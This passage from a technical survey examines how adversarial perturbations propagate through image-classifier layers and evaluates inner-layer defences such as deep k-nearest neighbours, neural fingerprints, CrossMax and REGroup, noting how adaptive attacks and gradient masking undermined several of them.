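Steady growth could also explain why probes fail so suddenly in some networks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the relative change is 1% at the first layer and grows by 15% with each further layer. It reaches 4% after 10 further layers, 16% after 20 and 66% after 30. A probe that works for changes of up to 30% would work through the 24th further layer and fail from the 25th, even though the change grows at the same rate throughout.

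If this account is right, readouts should fail earlier when the budget is larger. In the same example, a change that started at 5% would pass 30% after 13 steps. The early failures on MNIST at 77/255 fit this, but one of the CIFAR-10 studies also found early failures at only 8/255, so the budget can't be the only factor. Liao and colleagues' measure also counts every change in the activations, including ones unrelated to the class.

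### Real evidence for the wrong class

Accumulation doesn't tell us what the harmful direction means. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it often contains patterns that really do predict the target class. They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is a non-robust feature if it is useful on normal pictures but an attacker can make that average negative:

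E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] < 0

Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the budget lets an attacker change it by only 0.1, a cat still scores at least 0.9, so the feature is robust. If the budget allows a change of 1.5, the attacker can lower a cat's score to −0.5, which is on the dog side, so the feature is not robust. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature equally because it doesn't involve an attacker.

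To test whether perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to people:

1. They took a CIFAR-10 training picture, say of a dog, and chose a target class, say "frog".
2. They perturbed the picture until an ordinarily trained network classified it as a frog.
3. They labelled the perturbed picture "frog" and added it to the new training set.
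4. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on normal pictures with their correct labels.

The perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the picture, that is about 2.3/255 per pixel value.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
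| Perturbed pictures, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. There, every picture had the label of the next class in the list, so pictures of dogs were labelled "frog" and pictures of frogs were labelled "horse". A network that learned what people see in these pictures would call a normal frog a horse and score 0%. The network scored 43.7%, over four times the 10% expected from guessing, so it must have learned something about frogs from perturbed pictures of dogs.

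As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robustly trained network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed targets. In the fixed case, the new network learned the shifted labels from the visible content of the pictures.

The perturbed picture therefore contains both the robust features of a dog, which people see, and non-robust features of a frog. A hidden layer that represents both is correct. This makes it less surprising that probes can read the true class in layers where the perturbation has already changed the activations. It also offers another interpretation of the units for birds' heads that respond to attacked pictures of other objects. They may be detecting patterns that usually occur with birds.

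In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a training picture x and another picture chosen at random, then altered the second picture until its activations in the last hidden layer approximately matched those of x. They gave the result the label of x. When they used an ordinary network for the matching, the altered pictures still tended to look like the ones they started from, as in Sabour and colleagues' attack. Yet a new network trained on the altered pictures reached 87.7% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures. Matching the activations had apparently introduced patterns that predict the class of x.

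A network trained in the ordinary way on pictures made with a robustly trained network reached 85.4% accuracy. Under an attack of length 0.25, it was right on 48.2% of pictures, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original pictures. Removing non-robust features from the training pictures therefore makes a network more robust, although it remains far from secure.

Non-robust features can't explain every attack, though, since Sabour and colleagues' method worked just as well on a network with random weights.

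### Objections to the relabelling experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asks whether the new network learned from faint traces of robust features instead. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. When the targets are chosen at random, the feature starts out unrelated to the new labels, so even a shift of 0.1 towards the target creates a weak correlation that a network could learn from.

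Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target pictures using only ten features taken from a robust model. It was right on 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures, so robust features can explain part of the result. Goh compares this with 88%, but that matches Ilyas and colleagues' figure for the ImageNet groups. Their figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so robust features could explain a larger share of the result than Goh's comparison implies. However, Goh checked that the features were robust only up to a length of 0.25, half the limit used for the perturbations, so some may not be robust at the full limit.

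For the fixed targets, the same test gave 6.8%, below chance. Robust features in that set point to the wrong label, and a small perturbation can't reverse them. Goh accepts that non-robust features probably explain most of that result. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target set partly to rule out such leaks.

A non-robust feature might also be a mixture of a robust feature and a useless but very sensitive one. An attacker could reverse the combined feature by changing only the useless part, without adding any evidence for the target class. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but they answer that a network trained on such perturbations would not have learned to classify normal pictures.

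Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, shows that some perturbations exploit a fault in one particular classifier. He constructed adversarial pictures that don't transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify normal pictures well. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that adversarial errors can have causes other than non-robust features. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that perturbations can carry evidence for the target class, but we can't assume that every perturbation does.

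### More features than dimensions

Superposition offers a different account of how an attack can activate "gibbon" in a hidden layer. A layer with d activations has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1, so that the activations are h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. Reading feature j along its own direction gives

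vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum on the right is interference from the other features, which usually stays small because few features are active in any one picture. Suppose the gibbon direction has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 400 other features. If a normal picture activates ten of them at strength 1, they add at most 0.5 to the gibbon reading. An attacker who raises all 400 by 0.1 adds 2 (400 × 0.1 × 0.05).

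This applies the linear argument to features inside the network instead of pixels. In this invented example, no feature changes by more than 0.1, so a panda feature with a strength of 1 would stay nearly intact. The layer would still hold the panda but would also seem to hold a gibbon, even though the picture contains no gibbon pattern.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that a small artificial network became more vulnerable as it stored more features per dimension, but made only tentative claims about how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their networks compressed 100 input features into 20 hidden units and were trained to restore them. When the features were rarer in the training data, the networks stored more of them, and vulnerability generally rose too. Training on perturbed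 inputs reduced both vulnerability and the number of features stored per dimension.

The amount of superposition didn't fully explain vulnerability, even in these toy networks. Vulnerability dipped when pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and the robustly trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features also matters.

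Nobody can count all the features in a real network, so for ResNet-18 they measured superposition indirectly, by training sparse autoencoders to reconstruct the network's activations. Reconstruction was better for robustly trained networks, and they infer that robust training reduces superposition. However, activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not their features interfere less.

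Their count of active autoencoder features is more useful here because it compares layers. The table gives the average count for normal and attacked ImageNet pictures.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Normal | One-step attack | PGD | PGD relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.12 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.28 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.23 |
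| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.39 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.79 |

PGD raises the number of active features a little from the first layer and almost triples it in the last stage. If interference accumulated with depth, we would expect both this pattern and the late failure of the probes in ResNet-152. But an autoencoder may use more features for any activations unlike those it was trained on, so the increase doesn't prove that interference caused the error. The one-step attack barely raises the number in the last stage, which suggests that an attack doesn't need to activate many extra features there.

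Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived which perturbation should work best and checked whether attacks find it. Their artificial task gives the network several numbers as evidence for each class and asks which class has the largest total. A linear layer Wₑ compresses the input and a second one computes the logits. To move the answer from class j to class k, the best perturbation of a given length is proportional to

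Wₑᵀ (wₖ − wⱼ)

where wⱼ and wₖ are the weights that produce the two logits. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial error. In this task, a perturbation counts as adversarial only if the true class, recomputed from the changed input, stays the same.

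The same theory gives a reason why perturbations transfer between networks. When the input features were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the logits. They used only the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack, such as one that changes the answer from truck to car, would affect the logits of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

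The narrow layer explains part of the high correlation. With only two dimensions, any shift that raises "car" and lowers "truck" largely determines what happens to the other eight classes. It is hard to attribute the successful attacks with ten dimensions mainly to interference between classes, because the theory predicted so little of their effect. But interference can matter even without a narrow layer. In that setting, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made the activations vary in fewer directions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

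Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial errors. Stevinson and colleagues (ICML 2026) make the more cautious claim that it is sufficient to cause such errors but not necessary. Their work on image classifiers mainly concerns the last step before the answer, so it reveals little about where in the network the true class becomes unreadable.

Superposition and non-robust features can both contribute to the error. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from mislabelled perturbed pictures because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. If different networks arrange their features similarly, a pattern that activates "frog" by interference in one may do so in another. But in Ilyas and colleagues' account, the hidden layer responds to a pattern that also occurs in normal pictures of frogs, whereas under pure interference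 its response is a sum of small responses to other things.

### Retraining only some of the layers

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tried to locate the weakness by retraining parts of a network. They divided two VGG and two ResNet networks into six blocks each. In an ordinarily trained network, they reset all blocks before or after a chosen point and retrained them on perturbed pictures, keeping the other blocks frozen. They also retrained some blocks of a robustly trained network on normal pictures.

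On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, retraining the early blocks on perturbed pictures made the network much more robust, but retraining only the late blocks did not. In a robustly trained network, retraining just the first two blocks on normal pictures removed the robustness but hardly changed accuracy on normal pictures. As the dividing point between early and late layers moved one layer at a time in ResNet-18, the first layer brought the largest gain, and the gains levelled off after the seventh.

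They also tried every combination of ResNet-18's blocks and found none that made up for leaving the early ones unprotected. On full ImageNet, where they tested only ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255, the middle blocks mattered too. Their claim that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet. The block-swapping experiment on CLIP also suggested that the shallow blocks matter.

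Siddiqui and Breuel also compared ResNet-50's activations for normal and attacked pictures by mapping them onto a plane. The two groups already differed substantially after the first block, and by the fourth they barely overlapped. In a robustly trained network, the two groups were much more alike at every depth.

This can be consistent with Carrara and colleagues' finding that attacked pictures have a normal number of neighbours from the target class in one of Inception-v3's last layers. A perturbed picture can be closer to Chihuahuas than to any other class and still lie outside the range of normal Chihuahuas. The results may also differ because Siddiqui and Breuel compared activations at single positions in the feature maps, and because projecting activations onto a plane can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

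### Early changes and late errors

The retraining results seem hard to reconcile with the probe results, in which the true class stays readable until the last few layers of ResNet-152. If the weakness lies in the early layers, one might expect the class to become unreadable there.

Retraining, however, shows where a change to the network can stop the attack, while a probe shows where the class is still readable. In the earlier example of steady growth, a change of 1% in the first layer grew to 66% after 30 more layers. If retraining cut the initial change to 0.1%, the final change would be 6.6%, well within what the probe could tolerate. Whether the attack succeeds would then depend on the early layers, even though a probe there gives the right class with or without retraining.

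Retraining only the late layers is less effective because small changes in the pixels can still produce many different changes in the activations of the frozen early layers. The attacker can search among these for one that misleads the retrained late layers.

An early layer can change considerably with little effect on a linear probe that reads out the class. Take a layer with 512 activations and a probe whose weight vector has length 1. A shift of length 3 in a random direction typically changes the probe's score by only 3/√512, or about 0.13, while a shift of the same length along the probe's own direction changes it by 3. A map of the activations or a count of active features could still reveal the random shift. Later layers may combine the activations differently and turn the random shift into a higher score for the target class.

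This would explain how early changes and late errors can occur in the same network, but these studies used different networks and attacks, so it remains a hypothesis. An experiment could test it by splitting the shift in an early layer into the part that affects the class probe and the part that doesn't, then undoing only one of them. If the hypothesis is right, undoing the part that doesn't affect the probe should often restore the correct answer. Restoring all of the layer's original activations wouldn't test the hypothesis, because every later layer would then compute exactly what it did for the original picture.

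## Defences that rely on what the inner layers retain

If a middle layer still holds readable evidence of a panda when the network answers "gibbon", a defence can reject the picture because the layer and the answer disagree, or correct the answer by reading the class from the layer. Researchers have built defences of both kinds, and most did well in their first tests. But those tests mostly used attacks on the network's output alone, which can leave the true class readable until the last few layers, as happened in ResNet-152. A defence also has to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the defence as well as the network.

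### Checking an answer against the training images

Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* is the model case for detection. It leaves the trained network unchanged and replaces only the way it arrives at an answer:

1. Run every training image through the network and store each layer's activations together with the image's label.
2. For a new picture z, find the k training images at each layer whose activations point in the most similar direction. A hashing method that groups similar lists of numbers keeps this search fast.
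3. For each class j, count the neighbours, over all layers, that belong to some other class. This count is the nonconformity, α(z, j).
4. Compute the same count for a separate set of labelled images, the calibration set, using each image's own class. This shows how much disagreement is normal.
5. Let pⱼ(z) be the share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least α(z, j).

The method outputs the class with the highest p as its answer. It reports that p as the answer's credibility, and 1 minus the second-highest p as the answer's confidence.

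Suppose a network with four layers labels a perturbed image of a panda "gibbon", and the method looks up 75 neighbours at each layer. The counts are invented.

| Class of the neighbours | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Total | Nonconformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 70 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 175 | 125 |
| Gibbon | 0 | 5 | 20 | 70 | 95 | 205 |
| Other | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 30 | – |

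If 20 of 1,000 calibration images have a nonconformity of 125 or more, and one has 205 or more, then p is 0.02 for "panda" and 0.001 for "gibbon". The method predicts "panda", with a confidence of 0.999 and a credibility of 0.02. The confidence is high only because "gibbon" fits even worse. The low credibility is the warning sign, since 98% of the calibration images fit their own class better than this image fits "panda".

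Papernot and McDaniel argue that whenever a network misclassifies a picture, one of its layers must have moved the picture from the correct class towards the wrong one, because the picture starts in the correct class. The picture does show the correct class, but its neighbours may not belong to that class. In the early layers of Inception-v3, even genuine photographs have few neighbours of their own class. With real photographs, the first two columns of the table would probably show much weaker support for the panda.

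They also argue that the method should be hard to fool, because an attacker would have to make the picture resemble training images of the wrong class at every layer, including the early ones that detect edges and colours. The attacks that imitated another photograph's activations showed that early layers are hard to overwrite. But the neighbours in those layers also provide the least information about the class. The nonconformity counts all layers equally, so an attacker might fail in the early layers and still fool the method overall.

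### How well detectors do against ordinary attacks

Carrara and colleagues use their neighbour scores in a simpler rule that rejects a picture when a single layer gives the predicted class too little support. With the threshold set so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, their best version was right 85% of the time on OverFeat and 79% on Inception-v3, averaged over two attacks for each network.

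On OverFeat, a much lower threshold kept more than 98% of the genuine, correctly classified pictures. It still rejected more than half of the pictures from one attack and more than 40% of those from the other. The attacks it missed often involved similar classes, such as a Greater Swiss Mountain dog that the network labelled a Bernese mountain dog. A picture of one of these dogs has many neighbours of the other breed even before an attack.

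A detector with 85% accuracy is less useful when attacks are rare, because most of its alarms would be false. Among 100,000 pictures, 100 of them attacks, it would catch 85 attacks but also reject about 15,000 genuine pictures, so only about one alarm in 177 would be real.

A more recent detector, described in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024), has far fewer false alarms. They sample 100,000 "fingerprints", each a set of 50 units chosen at random from a network's last layers, and average the activations of the units in each set. For each class, they compare these averages on genuine pictures of that class with the averages on attacked pictures that the network assigns to it. They keep the 20 fingerprints that separate the two groups best.

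To test a new picture, the detector computes how likely its 20 values are for a genuine member of the predicted class and how likely they are for an attacked picture. It raises an alarm if the first likelihood is too low relative to the second. On ImageNet, with 1% false alarms, it caught between 96.5% and 98.7% of attacks on Inception-v3 and a vision transformer. A version fitted without attacked pictures caught between 93.6% and 97.4%. If 100 of 100,000 pictures were attacked, the better version would raise about ten false alarms for every attack it caught.

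The test conditions were favourable, though. Fisher and colleagues used only genuine pictures for which the network gave the correct class a probability of at least 50%, which excluded many that would look unusual. They also stopped each attack once the target class reached 70% probability, usually after three to ten steps. In other experiments, attacks that stopped early changed the inner layers less than attacks that used their whole budget.

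Fisher and colleagues expected the method to work because they think many units hold information about the true class but have little influence on the answer, so an attack leaves them mostly unchanged. The detection rates are compatible with this idea but don't confirm it, because a fingerprint only has to distinguish a real toucan from an image altered to be classified as one. Any unusual pattern of activations would be enough, whether or not it came from the goldfish or scorpion in the original picture.

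### When the attacker knows about the detector

Carrara and colleagues gave two reasons why hidden layers should be more trustworthy than the classifier's answer: attacked pictures still look right to people, and attack algorithms target only the final classification. The second reason fails against an adaptive attacker, who also optimizes the attack to fool the detector.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten of the published detectors they tested. They concluded that the properties that seemed to mark adversarial images were not intrinsic to them. Earlier attacks had produced those properties only because their objectives did not penalise them.

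Nearest-neighbour methods are harder to test fairly. The number of neighbours from a class stays the same when a pixel changes slightly, then jumps when one training image replaces another among the nearest. This is another case of gradient masking, because gradient-based attacks get no useful direction from such a count. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019), Sitawarin and Wagner designed an attack that avoids this problem and fooled Papernot and McDaniel's method much more often than earlier attacks had. The method's early results therefore partly reflected the weakness of the attacks used to test it.

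Fisher and colleagues point out that a detector can fail even if nobody finds a way to optimise against it. Someone with a copy of the system can make many attacked pictures, test them in private, and use only those that get through. If a detector catches 99.9% of attacks, about three of every 3,000 attacked pictures will pass. They therefore propose building a large bank of fingerprints and drawing a few at random for each picture, so the attacker can't know which ones will apply.

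Choosing fingerprints at random helps only if a picture that passes one set usually fails others. The fingerprints share few units, but they all average activations from the same last layers. Sabour and colleagues made pictures whose late activations almost matched those of a genuine member of the target class, and such a picture might pass most of the fingerprints at once. Fisher and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack, so their detection rates apply only to attackers who ignore the detector.

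There is also a theoretical reason to distrust very good detection results. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows how to turn a reliable detector into a robust classifier. The construction assumes that the detector accepts a genuine picture x and that, for every picture within a distance ε of x, either the detector rejects it or the network classifies it correctly. If someone changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x′, the new classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the network's answer for that picture.

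The search must succeed because x itself is within its range. Anything it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so the network's answer for it must be correct. A detector reliable at 8/255 would therefore give a classifier robust at 4/255. The search would take far too long in practice, but this doesn't affect the logic. Tramèr checked published detectors and found that most of their claims would imply classifiers far more robust than any known. It is more likely that the detectors' tests were too weak than that the researchers had solved a much harder problem without noticing.

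### CrossMax

Correcting an answer is more ambitious than rejecting the picture, since the defence has to name the true class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to use the class that their probes could still read in most layers. If a defence averages the logits from all the layers' classifiers, an attacker can win by raising one layer's logit for the wrong class very high. Their alternative, CrossMax, borrows from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so one extreme bid can't set the price.

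The table shows CrossMax applied to invented logits from three layers. The input is a picture of a dog that an attacker wants the network to label "car". Each cell lists the scores for dog, cat and car, in that order.

| | Logits | After subtracting each layer's highest score | After subtracting each class's highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, 0, −3 |
| Layer 2 | 3, 0, 2 | 0, −3, −1 | 0, −1, −1 |
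| Layer 3 | 1, 0, 9 | −8, −9, 0 | −8, −7, 0 |
| Combined | Mean: 2.67, 0.67, 4 | | Median: 0, −1, −1 |

"Car" has the highest mean, entirely because of the 9 in layer 3. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that no layer can dominate by having large logits. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores, so that no class can win because of a single layer. The median of the resulting scores is highest for "dog", and it would still be highest if the attacker raised the 9 to 90.

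The last subtraction measures each class against its own best result. As a side effect, "cat" ties with "car" even though no layer ranks "cat" first. A class that comes a close second in every layer can even beat classes that each come first in one layer.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan take the median score across separate networks. They take the k-th highest score across the layers of one network, and their released code uses the third highest.

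Another part of the full defence, which doesn't depend on inner layers, gives the network four copies of each picture at different resolutions, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, with random noise, small shifts, and changes of contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan adapted a ResNet-152 to this input and tested it with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks used by the public leaderboard RobustBench. At a budget of 8/255, they report about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without training on adversarial images. This was close to the best robustly trained networks on CIFAR-10 and about 5 percentage points better than them on CIFAR-100.

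When they attacked the defended network by optimising a picture towards a chosen class, the picture started to look like that class to people too. Robustly trained networks often behave this way, so this seemed to be independent evidence that the defence worked.

### Why the first test was misleading

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its released code and retested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Their AutoAttack results were similar to those in the code's documentation. Their adaptive attacks used the same budget of 8/255.

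| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD pictures made against a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Best result of the adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The fourth row shows the problem most clearly. Attacking a simpler version of the defence, with an ordinary average in place of CrossMax, produced pictures that fooled the real defence more often than pictures made by attacking it directly. The perturbations existed, but CrossMax made them hard to find. It takes its score for each class from one layer at a time, and the layer it uses keeps changing as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan present this as an advantage, because the attacker's target keeps changing too. It probably also explains why the gradient is not much help in finding the perturbations.

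The random noise and shifts also masked the gradient. Zhang and colleagues plotted the training loss around a picture and found a surface full of sharp spikes, where an attack easily gets stuck. The surface became much smoother when they switched off the randomness.

They also tested the original attack by replacing the network's last layer with one trained to guarantee that a misclassified picture exists close to every test picture. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it can't show that a defence has few such errors.

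The recognisable perturbations turned out to be weak evidence of robustness. Many robust networks produce them, but networks with little robustness can too. Zhang and colleagues mention one such network, an earlier defence called ME-Net.

Their first report contained a serious mistake. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's result instead of from the original picture, so some perturbations could be ten times as large as allowed. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. The researchers now save the attacked pictures and check them with a separate program.

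The new figures come from 100 test pictures, so sampling alone gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That is far too small to explain the gap between 11% and 62%, and 11% is close to the 10% that random guessing would score on CIFAR-10 under any attack. The figures apply to the released code, not to the larger unreleased models behind the 72% claim, although those models rely on the same ideas.

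The probe curves describe attacks on the network's output, so these results don't contradict them. The results show that an attacker who takes the inner classifiers into account can make most of them fail together, within the same budget. They also weaken two findings by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, who report that combining ten ordinary ResNet-18 networks with CrossMax gave 17 times the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 at 6/255, and that combined layers of a vision transformer resisted attack better than its last layer. Gradient masking could account for much of both findings, so the transformer's layers may not be as hard to fool together as they seemed.

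### Other ways to recover the class

*REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) uses only the order in which each layer ranks the classes. With the logits from the CrossMax example, layer 1 ranks dog, cat, car; layer 2 ranks dog, car, cat; and layer 3 ranks car, dog, cat. The method scores the classes with a Borda count, which gives each class one point for every class ranked below it in each layer. "Dog" gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points, "car" 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and "cat" 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Raising layer 3's logit for "car" from 9 to 90 would not change these scores, because the ranking would stay the same.

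REGroup gets its rankings without training a classifier. Most layers in these networks end by replacing negative values with zero, and REGroup uses the values from before this step. It adds up the positive and negative values in each feature map separately, which gives two lists per layer, and scales each list to sum to 1. It then compares each list with the average list for each class, computed from 50 correctly classified training images per class, and ranks the 1,000 classes by how well they match. The last five layers therefore give ten rankings, two per layer.

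REGroup recovered the true class for 48% of the pictures that ResNet-50 had classified correctly before an attack with a budget of 4/255. On the whole ImageNet validation set, with a budget of 16/255, it ranked the true class first for 22% of the pictures and in the top five for 65%, while the network's own top five never contained it. An output attack can therefore leave a good deal of recoverable evidence of the true class even in the last five layers of a network that sorts full-sized photographs into 1,000 classes.

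The network discards the negative values before the next layer. Tiwari and colleagues found that rankings based only on these values sometimes did better than those based on positive ones. When the rankings use only negative values, the readout recovers content that the network's later layers never receive and so can't use.

Tiwari and colleagues argue that REGroup doesn't depend on gradient masking, since it also does well against attacks that use no gradients. But they made all the attack images to fool the original network, not the combined rankings. Attacks that don't target REGroup can't show whether it would hide its errors, whatever method they use. The paper's own review of earlier work gives reason for caution, listing five ImageNet defences whose claimed accuracies of between 28% and 86% under attack fell to 0.1% or less in later tests.

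Sun and colleagues use their class averages both to detect attacked pictures and to correct the classifier's answers. If a picture's activations don't resemble any class average closely enough over several blocks, their system treats the picture as attacked and takes the class from a vote among three middle blocks. It detected 80% of attacked pictures with ResNet-20 and 83% with ResNet-18. They set the detection threshold by comparing genuine and attacked pictures and chose the three blocks by their accuracy under attack, although they write that the method uses no prior information about attacks. They didn't test an adaptive attack either.

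*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes a method that corrects labels without reading the inner layers. Once a detector has flagged a picture, the method perturbs it again, away from the network's current answer, and takes the first different class that appears. This should work because many attacks stop as soon as the answer changes, which leaves the picture just beyond the boundary of its true class.

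Morimoto and colleagues' method worked for more than 90% of pictures from seven untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The corrections were tiny, averaging 0.0008 in length for one attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.27 for the original perturbations. In such cases the picture is only just misclassified, and the true class probably still has the second-highest logit. Morimoto and colleagues compare their method with blurring, image compression and several other techniques, but not with choosing the class with the second-highest logit, which might do nearly as well.

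The method is much less reliable when an attack moves the image further. For one-step attacks, it recovered the true class in 92 to 99% of cases when the target was the class the network originally ranked second, but in only 12 to 17% when the target was the fifth-ranked class. For a many-step attack that needed smaller perturbations, it still recovered the true class in 85 to 89% of cases. Morimoto and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker, which would have no reason to stop at the boundary.

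This method always changes the label of a flagged picture, so it also introduces an error whenever the detector mistakenly flags a correctly classified one. The ImageNet detectors tested mistakenly flagged between 11 and 14% of ordinary pictures.

### Compared with robust training

Robust training takes the attacker into account from the start. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

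max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y; θ)

where J is again the training loss and δ the perturbation. At every step, the training program attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights so that this attack works less well. According to Zhang and colleagues, it is the one kind of defence without a mathematical guarantee that has repeatedly survived serious testing.

Defences that read the inner layers are attractive mainly because they can avoid the computation that robust training requires. Tiwari and colleagues cite a robustly trained ResNet-101 that took 38 hours on 128 graphics processors. Both kinds of defence lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures.

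| Defence | Images and budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | What the attack targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of middle blocks, ResNet-18 (Sun and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80.0% | 46.1% | The original network only |
| Robustly trained ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.5% | 50.7% | The whole system |
| REGroup, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 16/255 | 66% | 22% | The original network only |
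| Robustly trained ResNet-152 | ImageNet, 16/255 | 63% | 45% | The whole system |
| CrossMax, ResNet-152 (Zhang and colleagues' test) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 88.9% | 10.9% | The whole system |

Sun and colleagues describe the small gap between the first two rows as an acceptable trade-off for avoiding robust training, but the two rows measure accuracy against different kinds of attack. The robustly trained ResNet-18 reached 50.7% against an attack on everything that determined its answer. The vote reached 46.1% against an attack on the underlying network, whose answer the vote had partly replaced. CrossMax lost about 50 points when the attack properly took the defence into account. Nobody has measured how much the vote would lose under such an attack, and the drop might be smaller or larger than CrossMax's.

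Tiwari and colleagues claim better results than robust training on ImageNet, but in their comparison REGroup beats only an older robustly trained Inception-v3, which scores 1.5%. They took the results for the other defences from earlier papers, so the networks and attacks don't match exactly.

The best robustly trained networks do considerably better than the ResNet-18 in the table. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's comparisons imply that, as of August 2024, the record accuracy on attacked pictures at 8/255 was about 73% for CIFAR-10 and 42 or 43% for CIFAR-100.

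Robust training also changes the inner layers. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani et al., 2022) compared the layers of robustly and ordinarily trained networks and found that those of the robust networks were less specialised. If early and late layers are more alike, a disagreement between them may be a less useful warning. Combining layers may also help less in a robust network, because their readouts would tend to make the same mistakes.

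*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) explains why robust networks lose some accuracy. A robust network can't change its answer abruptly, so it has trouble separating two very similar pictures of different classes. The paper proposes keeping the robust network's hidden layer but replacing its final classifier with a nearest-neighbour vote, which can change abruptly between two nearby points. The resistance to attack has to come mainly from the network's training, and the vote on the hidden layer is meant to recover some of the lost accuracy.

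### Uses without an attacker

The objections about adaptive attacks don't apply when nobody is trying to deceive the network, because ordinary errors don't change in response to a detector. A threshold that catches half the errors in a large sample of past pictures should catch about half in similar new ones.

The evidence that hidden layers help with ordinary errors is modest. Using early exits to correct these errors raised accuracy by at most one or two percentage points. Carrara and colleagues tried their detector on genuine photographs that OverFeat had misclassified. When the threshold was set so that missed errors and false alarms were equally common, the detector was right between 58% and 72% of the time, depending on the layer and the scoring rule. At a low threshold that kept 98% of correct answers, it rejected only about a tenth of the errors.

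A wrong answer on an untouched photograph usually has some basis in the picture, so the photograph's neighbours often support it. A tabby cat that the network calls a tiger cat will have plenty of tiger cats nearby, so a detector that flags answers with little support will miss the error.

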